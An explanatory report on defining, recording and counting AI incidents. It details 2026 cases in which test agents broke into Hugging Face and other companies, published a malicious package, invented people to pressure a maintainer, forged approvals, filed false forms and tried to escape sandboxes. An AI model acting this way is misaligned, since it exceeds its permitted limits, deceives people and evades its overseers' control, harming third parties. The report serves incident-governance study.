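# AI incidents: whether they are an emergency, and what a reporting regime would need

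## What an AI incident is and who keeps the records

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm, such as a death, a theft, a breach of privacy or a false entry in a medical record. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. Since 2018 a few organisations have built public records of such events, and some governments now require companies to report the most serious ones. Working out how common incidents are, and what to do about them, requires first deciding what counts as one and finding out who records them.

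An ordinary example comes from a urologist's appointment in Australia. The patient agreed to let an "AI scribe", a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the notes, transcribe the conversation. The scribe added a false claim that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms, which caused the patient a good deal of stress. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, covered the case in August 2026. By September, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, listed it as number 1695 on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page.

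Number 8 in the same catalogue is a near miss in which self-driving Uber cars ran red lights but hurt nobody. The cars avoided causing an injury through luck, such as an empty crossing or another driver braking in time.

### Does a near miss count?

Whether the red-light case is an "AI incident" depends on the definition. It qualifies under the one used by the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), who count any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the Uber cars as an example of near harm, because their behaviour would have caused harm but for other factors in their surroundings.

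The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, or a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The Uber case does not meet this definition, because nobody was hurt and running a red light does not break a law protecting those rights. It fits the OECD's separate category of "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

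The AIID and the OECD also differ in how much evidence they require. The AIID's editors can log a case on the strength of an allegation, and four of the five headlines on its front page in September 2026 contain the word "reportedly" or "allegedly". Under the OECD's definition, somebody has to judge that the system did lead to the harm. The AIID also has a category called "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or come to light, which Paeth and colleagues planned to bring into line with the OECD's hazards. Even then, the AIID would count near misses as incidents while the OECD counted them as hazards, so anyone who merged the two lists would have to re-sort the near misses case by case.

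Definitions of an AI incident differ partly because they serve different purposes. A catalogue meant for learning benefits from including near misses, which teach much the same lesson as accidents with less harm. A definition that governments may base legal duties on has to be narrower, or companies will send regulators too many trivial reports. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports on a closed-door session that The Future Society, a policy organisation, held in London with 36 experts from 12 countries. It describes the same trade-off between reporting duties so narrow that they miss early warnings and duties so wide that they create noise. It recommends a broad definition with graded obligations, so that companies must report severe incidents and may volunteer near misses.

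The London participants also disagreed about whether to count misuse. Some definitions cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include people using a working system to cause harm. The AIID includes misuse, and much of the database is about it. Of those five front-page entries, only the one about the medical scribe involves a system that failed on its own. The others concern two police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and an attacker who reportedly planned a stabbing with the help of ChatGPT.

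Some cases fall between harm and near miss. In 2026 security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (systems that use software tools to pursue a goal). They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let one program act on another's behalf. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong near miss. On a five-level scale, it rates the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at level 4 or 5. Because some harm occurred, an editor following the OECD's definition could argue for calling the case an incident, but it is worth recording mostly because of the harm that was possible.

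Incidents are also hard to count, because harm does not always come in separate events. When users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, the AIID recorded them all under a single number, 1329. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether such a case is one incident or millions, and where a single incident begins and ends. Gomez and colleagues argue that some harms are not events at all. Their example is psychological harm from long conversations with chatbots. They call this a "standing condition", meaning that it is real and continuous, affects large numbers of people, and has no moment of onset to record.

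### Incidents, emergencies and crises

Classifying something as an incident does not establish how urgent it is. According to Gomez and colleagues, Nguyen (2025), in an explainer on AI crises for The Future Society, distinguishes incidents from emergencies and crises and proposes crisis preparedness as a goal of governance. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, another public record, instead includes "emergency" and "crisis" in its definition of an incident, as forms that an incident may take.

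One workable way to distinguish incidents, emergencies and crises is by the response they require. Somebody should record an incident and learn from it. In an emergency, people have to act faster than ordinary procedures allow, containing the danger first and investigating later. A crisis is one or more emergencies that strain the capacity of institutions to cope. The OECD's term "AI disaster", which ranks above "serious incident", is close to this meaning of crisis. EWSolutions' *AI incidents a rising tide of trouble* quotes the OECD's wording, in which an AI disaster disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope".

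The severity of an AI event doesn't always match its urgency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Nobody has been hurt, so by the OECD's definition there may be no incident yet. But it would still be an emergency, and a government would need to know within hours which agency was in charge and what legal power it had to shut the machines down. If the medical scribe's error turned up in ten thousand clinics, it would do a great deal of harm and regulators ought to act on it, but they could probably do so through the usual channels.

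The choice of word affects who gets to decide. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis, and officials or technical experts can bypass the points where others would normally block a decision. This allows a fast response if people accept the authority as legitimate, but the response fragments or stalls if they contest it. So a politician who calls AI a crisis is partly asking for permission to skip some of the usual checks.

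Setting the threshold in advance would help, but it is hard to do. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block a joint response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, argues for emergency protocols covering AI systems that escape human control. Slow-moving harms are even harder to fit to a threshold. At the London session, some participants regarded rapid job losses from automation as the technology working normally, while others saw a reportable harm or even a crisis.

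### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the oldest of the public efforts. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) traces it to late 2018, when Sean McGregor noticed that aviation and nuclear power systematically collect records of their failures and use them to improve safety. AI had no such practice, and companies were repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership on AI helped with the database at first, and the Responsible AI Collaborative was later founded to run it. Zachary Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed to the first criteria for what to include, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022).

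McGregor drew on aviation's reporting culture as well as its idea of an archive. In McGregor's account, pilots and engineers report failures because they trust the system to prevent a recurrence and not to punish people who speak up. The name "Collaborative" expressed a hope that companies and governments would gather and share their own cases in the same spirit. Eight years later, McGregor writes, that has not happened as the founders hoped.

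The AIID still depends on members of the public to submit reports, which are usually news stories but sometimes official documents such as a prosecutor's press release. A leaderboard credits the people who submit the most. Editors check each queued report against a written guide and decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Reports and incidents are numbered separately because one incident can have many reports. In September 2026 the numbering had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports. Incidents are numbered in the order editors enter them, not the order in which they happened. For example, incident 1690, a Kansas police lieutenant's misuse of a license plate reader, is based on a television report from 2022.

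The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) uses software to find cases in the news instead of relying on people to submit them. It entered its first phase in 2023 and follows the international press in real time. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page calls it a "reality check" on whether the official definition works in practice, and says that incidents in the media are probably a small subset of the total. Software can cover far more newspapers than a team of editors can, but neither can find an event that no one has made public.

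The AIAAIC Repository, which also accepts submissions from the public, includes that limitation in its definition. It defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm. Taken literally, this means that a failure a company keeps secret is not an incident until someone leaks it. The potential-harm clause seems to be a recent addition, because the version quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) does not contain it. The Uber cars would count under the newer wording.

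The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Repository, is useful mainly for how it sorts cases. It uses two schemes, which Sidhu and colleagues describe. The causal scheme classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The other scheme divides harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Under the causal scheme, the medical scribe would be recorded as an AI system acting unintentionally after release, and the Kansas lieutenant as a human acting intentionally after release. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since fixing transcription errors would not prevent stalking.

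Sidhu and colleagues think having many classification schemes does less damage than having many definitions. A scheme for causes and a scheme for harms cover different things, so one database can use both. The AIID hosts several schemes, on the theory that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, though nobody has yet applied any of them to the entire collection. Conflicting definitions cause more trouble because a definition can determine who must report to whom.

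The people who keep these records talk to one another. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) thanks McGregor, among others, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* acknowledges the OECD's influence.

### From detection to change

Collecting cases is one part of a larger job. A reporting regime consists of the rules and bodies that decide which incidents people must report, to whom and how fast, and what happens next. Its work has four steps, in this order:

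1. Detect the incident.
2. Report it to someone who can act on it.
3. Investigate why it happened.
4. Change something so that it does not happen again.

In the medical scribe case, someone first has to notice the false line, probably the patient or the doctor, since the software that wrote it is unlikely to flag it. Even large technology companies depend on people to notice failures. In one analysis of cloud services for generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The clinic then has to tell the maker of the scribe, and perhaps a health regulator, because correcting its own file protects only that patient. An investigator would want the recording, the draft and the software version to find out whether the program misheard a word or invented the claim, and whether the doctor read the notes before filing them.

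The public databases contribute mostly to the second step, and they do so late, after a journalist or a court has brought the case to light. Their editors cannot demand a company's logs or order a repair. Mengesha and colleagues add that incident databases sort failures by cause and harm but not by remedy, so an official who looks up a past case will learn what went wrong but not which government powers would have helped. California, New York and the European Union now have legal duties to report, but these do not close that gap by themselves, because "reporting is not response", as The Future Society's *AI security policy* page puts it. In the scribe's case, a response might mean that the maker corrects the software, or that clinics make doctors approve every note before it enters a record. Someone would then have to check some months later whether the false entries had stopped.

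## The AI agent incidents disclosed in 2026 and how they came to light

Several of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 did not know that anything had happened. Most of the cases below are control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without anyone telling it to. In some of them, the operator had set those limits badly. Nearly all happened during tests by frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) or by government bodies that check their models.

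### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from other systems, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

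The agents reached the public internet on July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their exercises and went looking for them. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on 41 of the servers that handle its datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud service Modal was running. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

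Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13, after about two and a half days of activity inside its infrastructure. On July 16, it told the public that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

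On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research network, with no visible link to Hugging Face. While tracing that activity on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and had found the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the breach, and it told the public on July 21.

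OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, one day before the agents got online again. Its monitoring had worked at least twice before the breach, but people judged the results to be minor, and the incident response leaders did not realize at the time that agents were coordinating through messages. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

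### The four intrusions in Anthropic's records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Starting on July 23, staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three intrusions, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

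All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Claude's prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but unknown to either company, a misconfiguration in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the internet accessible.

In the first case, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model worked out in every run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

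In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Early in the run it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, until PyPI's security systems removed it, and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

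The third intrusion involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it identified the target as real. Anthropic first presented the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but when it re-ran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking. Anthropic now says that the outcome may have been luck.

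Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on July 27 and published on July 30. By then it had reached only two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The July review also missed a case. It used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The runs included a January intrusion in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many other kinds of test. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no further case of similar severity. It disclosed the January intrusion on September 9, after notifying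 everyone affected.

Anthropic's explanation changed along with the count. In July it described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, because Claude had seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now thinks the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. These changes are a reason to trust a developer's first report more on dates than on causes, and to treat its count as a minimum.

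According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. This is why the intrusions took so long to discover.

### The case that government testers caught

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that week. It had given seven models a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so reaching it was not an escape. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions across 10 runs that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

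In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. It left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found those messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

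AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert human. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and says these affected real people and organisations. The two accounts are compatible, because a maintainer who has to deal with invented colleagues loses time even if the software is not harmed.

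The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its findings on August 4, and worked with the site to inform the users the agent had contacted. The alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

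The next disclosures involved much less dramatic behaviour. On October 9 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude working around restrictions on several websites, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and submitting sensitive forms it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. It said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

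Reporters identified one of the sites as the State Department's. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications there after the practice environments they were meant to use failed to load, as Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. They filed one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when the error came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

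The other form went to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models it sells to businesses, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department collects tips about open homicide cases, and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which the model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms.

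The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the department on October 7, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

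Anthropic considers these cases far less severe than the break-ins and says their real-world impact was minimal, which is a fair description of what happened. But the false tip was close to a near miss. It did little harm only because a spam filter caught it, and a detective who read it might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

### Disclosures by Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI made further disclosures in the autumn. Cross mentions one from September about agents getting out of their test environment. Others concerned leaked user images and an Australian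 government site.

### How long discovery took

The table below gives the dates for the eight cases described in detail above, with Anthropic's first three intrusions in one row. "Found" is the date when the developer or tester connected the event to its own agents. For Hugging Face, time is counted from when the agents entered its production systems.

| Case | First act | Found | Affected party told | Public told | First act to finding | Finding to telling the affected party |
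|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | April (earliest) | July 24 | July 27 (one victim not reached by July 30) | July 30 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
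| UK AISI test | July 25 | July 28 | By August 4 | August 4 | 3 days | 7 days at most |
| Visa applications | May (1), August (19) | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 | 23 weeks at most | Unclear |
| False tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 days | 9 days |

Finding an incident usually took much longer than telling people about it. The false tip became public after 83 days, and Anthropic didn't know about it for 72 of those days. The January intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would shorten only the last part of these delays. The Philadelphia police had grounds to complain about the nine days between discovery and notification, but most of their "two-month delay" came before the discovery, when nobody was reading the logs.

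Cases surfaced within days when an alarm went off while the agents were still active, as happened at AISI. They took weeks or months to surface when the developer relied on reviewing transcripts later. OpenAI falls somewhere in between, with a delay of nine days, or about eight weeks if counted from the warning signs its staff saw in late May.

### Who noticed

Anthropic found six of the eight cases in its own records, government testers found one, and outside researchers found none. Hugging Face, the victim in the remaining case, was the first to notice it.

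Outsiders saw parts of these incidents. PyPI's systems removed the malicious package, the open-source maintainer rejected the suspicious code, and the police department's filter caught the tip. These outsiders dealt with what reached them as they would with any hacker or crank, without learning that a company's test was behind it. Even Hugging Face worked out only that its attacker was an AI agent, not whose agent it was. Connecting an event to its source required the records of whoever was running the agent. Public databases that depend on news reports therefore have little chance of picking up this kind of incident until the developer publishes it.

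The discovery of one case also led to the discovery of four of the other seven. When Hugging Face discovered the attack, its findings helped OpenAI understand what its agents had done. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's first review, and the records that Anthropic then gathered for METR revealed the January intrusion. If Hugging Face's detection system had missed the attack, Anthropic might not have looked until much later, and the public record of 2026 would be considerably shorter.

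These incidents come from a few organisations that kept detailed records, searched them and chose to publish, so they don't represent all the harm that AI does, or even all the harm that agents do. Anthropic accounts for most of the list partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. A developer that deleted its transcripts or never read them would have nothing to disclose, however its agents had behaved. The list also leans heavily towards security tests, in which developers switch off protections that the public versions have and tell a model to attack something.

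The Australian medical scribe in the AI Incident Database was an ordinary product in everyday use, and its error came to light through a broadcaster rather than a developer's log search or a government test. An error becomes public this way only if somebody reads the notes, recognises the mistake and is upset enough to talk about it. A similar error in a file that no patient ever opens would probably appear in neither kind of record.

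## What rising incident counts can and cannot show

In August 2026 several newspapers reported that cases of AI systems slipping out of their users' control had nearly doubled in a month. The figures don't establish that the systems had become twice as likely to misbehave, because people may have used them more that month or posted about a larger share of the failures they saw. Public counts of AI incidents combine these effects, and separating them requires information that the counts don't contain.

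### What the running totals contain

In the second half of 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards from all years combined. That was roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's running total, which had reached 1,697 by September.

Annual incident counts from the AIID are hard to establish because editors often add cases long after they happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incident numbers that the database added from May to July 2026. Of the first 122, only 41 are dated within those three months. Another 47 date from 2025 or earlier, including a cryptocurrency scam from January 2020. Since 37 of those 47 are from 2025, the count for 2025 was still growing well into the following summer. A comparison of 2025 and 2026 made that autumn would therefore have used incomplete counts for both years.

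Incident counts can also surge because an editor searches one area more closely. After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton looked closely at the local press and then worked back through earlier coverage. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. On a chart, this would look like a sudden nationwide surge in deepfakes. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred. But the search did uncover real cases that the international press had ignored, so the earlier count for Kosovo was too low.

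The kind of incident driving a total also matters. Atherton puts 27 of the new entries under scams and impersonation and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, though several agent cases from late July missed the batch's cut-off. If deepfake investment adverts made the database grow quickly, that would be worth knowing, but it would be almost no evidence of whether AI agents were getting harder to control.

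The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to attract more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share is a useful check on the impression that everything is getting worse, but it doesn't measure safety, because the amount of AI news depends on product launches, investments and elections as well as on how much people use AI. If newspapers doubled their coverage of chip companies, incidents would make up a smaller share of AI news even if people were no safer.

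### The Loss of Control Observatory

The August headlines came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches the social network X for posts in which users describe an AI system acting against their instructions. It recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). In one kind of case, an agent that needed a person's approval before acting forged the approval.

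The Observatory acknowledges that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Eastern Eye adds that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, and that the Observatory thinks it is probably undercounting. The Observatory counts a case only if a user notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and writes about it on X. An accountant whose AI assistant quietly ignores an instruction is much less likely to do all of that than a programmer who uses X often.

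Press accounts disagree about when the count began, and the start date affects what July's rise means. Sina says the Observatory was founded in February 2026 and reports 1,664 cases for the year. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says monitoring began in November. An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), says the total covers cases up to August 9 and gives a recent pace of 11.3 cases a day, a record.

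Subtracting the June and July cases, and about 100 for early August, leaves roughly 1,100 for the months before June. If those months were February to May, the average was about 275 a month, so June would have been unusually quiet and July mostly a return to normal. If the count began in November, the average was about 157 a month, almost the same as June, and July would be a sharp rise after a flat trend. InternetUA reports that the Centre called the latest two months the highest on record, which fits the November start better if the Centre meant June and July. A full monthly series from the Centre would show whether July was unusual, as long as the monthly figures and the total use the same criteria.

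InternetUA also reports that the share of cases with more serious consequences rose. This is better evidence of a change than the count, because if people were only using AI more, mild and serious cases should both increase and the share of serious ones should stay about the same. But the share could also rise because of what people choose to post. After Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on July 16, developers who had read about it may have become more willing to post about an agent that got past a safeguard.

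### How a count combines three numbers

The number of reports in any period is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × incident rate × chance that someone reports an incident

Exposure is the amount of AI use or testing in which an incident could occur, such as the number of tasks people give to agents. The incident rate is the share of those tasks that go wrong. The last term covers every step by which an incident gets recorded. For the Observatory, it includes the chances that a user notices the failure, that the user posts about it, and that the Observatory finds the post.

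The Observatory's count could rise from 158 cases to 306 even if agents stayed exactly as reliable. Those two totals are real, but the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in June people gave agents 15.8 million tasks, one task in 1,000 went wrong, and users posted about 1% of the resulting 15,800 incidents. The Observatory would record 158 cases. In July, use grew by 30%, to 20.54 million tasks, and one task in 1,000 still went wrong, which makes 20,540 incidents. After a month of alarming news, users were 49% more likely to post an incident, so they posted about 1.49% of them. The Observatory would record 306 cases.

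The same two totals fit many other stories. All the percentages in this table are invented too:

| Change in use | Change in incident rate | Change in willingness to post | Reports in July, from 158 in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | None | +49% | About 306 |
| None | +94% | None | About 306 |
| +30% | −20% | +86% | About 306 |
| +30% | +113% | −30% | About 306 |

In the third row, the agents became more reliable while the count nearly doubled. In the last row, they became more than twice as likely to fail, and the count understated the deterioration because users had grown bored of posting about failures. Nobody can tell from the Observatory's figures alone which of these rows is right. A sceptic who says the rise is "just more usage" is therefore guessing as much as a politician who says AI is becoming twice as dangerous.

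The size and speed of a rise in incident counts can help identify its likely cause. A change in use or publicity could plausibly double a count within a month, but probably not increase it a hundredfold, because the number of users doesn't grow that fast and a news story has a limited effect.

### The report of "tens of thousands" of incidents

On September 26, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the number could grow well beyond that.

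The definition behind this number was very broad, covering any episode in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators "would consider problematic". Mills's examples range from hijacking websites and escaping sandboxes to creating message boards and self-prompting, in which a model writes its own instructions. The total included both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards. Some episodes happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which staff deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any real-world harm.

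Many of these episodes would probably not count as incidents under the AIID and OECD definitions. An agent that tries to get past an access restriction inside a sealed test and fails has harmed nobody, and may not have come close. But episodes not known to have caused harm may still have caused some. The companies were still investigating, and in several of the summer's cases the victims had not noticed the intrusions either.

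The total is also large because the companies run so many tests. Mills' sources said that Anthropic and other developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If, hypothetically, a company ran 400,000 tests and its models did something problematic in 5% of them, it would have 20,000 episodes to look into. The percentage could also be far smaller. This summer Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in its own records, and 0.01% of those would be 48,100. "Tens of thousands" of episodes could therefore come from a model that misbehaves in 5% of tests or from one that almost never does.

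Mills writes that the sheer number of incidents shows the problem to be "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The report supports a narrower conclusion, that company logs hold far more episodes than any public database. A rule requiring companies to report every such episode would therefore overwhelm the regulator. The report doesn't show that the unpublished cases resemble the published ones. The sources called the incidents comparable to those OpenAI had recently disclosed, but also said that they varied in severity.

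The number also depends on what counts as one incident. In a newsletter post in *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI agents that hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. A security team might log that as one incident, one per agent or one per request. If it logged each request, a single data-gathering job would account for a good part of "tens of thousands".

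### Why a test result is not a rate for ordinary use

A percentage applies only to the conditions in which the tester measured it, even though it looks more trustworthy than a raw total because it has a denominator. Mills cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Quoted alone, this sounds as though the model will try to escape in one of every 67 jobs that customers give it.

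The runs were adversarial experiments in which Anthropic gave the model tasks that it could not complete without leaving the sandbox. The 1.5% is therefore the chance that the model tries to escape when it would otherwise fail. Most ordinary tasks have a legitimate solution. If one ordinary task in 1,000 (an invented figure) could be completed only by leaving the sandbox, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would attempt an escape in about 15 tasks per million. Nobody has published the real figure for how often such tasks arise in ordinary work. The model might also try to escape more or less often outside a test.

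Incident rates can depend heavily on test conditions, so a higher rate doesn't by itself show that Claude is more dangerous. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's July review, the three intrusions spanned six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*. The rate in the British test was nearly 5,000 times higher.

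The two tests differed in several ways. Every run at the Institute had internet access, which gave the agents a chance to affect outsiders, while in most of Anthropic's runs Claude may never have got online. The Institute also counted other actions besides break-ins. Its 43 runs were not independent, because agents could use what earlier ones had left behind, so one run that went wrong could make several later ones go wrong too.

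A denominator that is too large can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four intrusions in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, or fewer than one per hundred million. But the search was deliberately broad and included logs from subagents, which are helper agents that handle parts of a main agent's task. A subagent sorting text in a closed environment could not have broken into anything, so including its transcript lowers the rate without providing any information about risk. The right denominator is the number of runs in which the incident could have happened.

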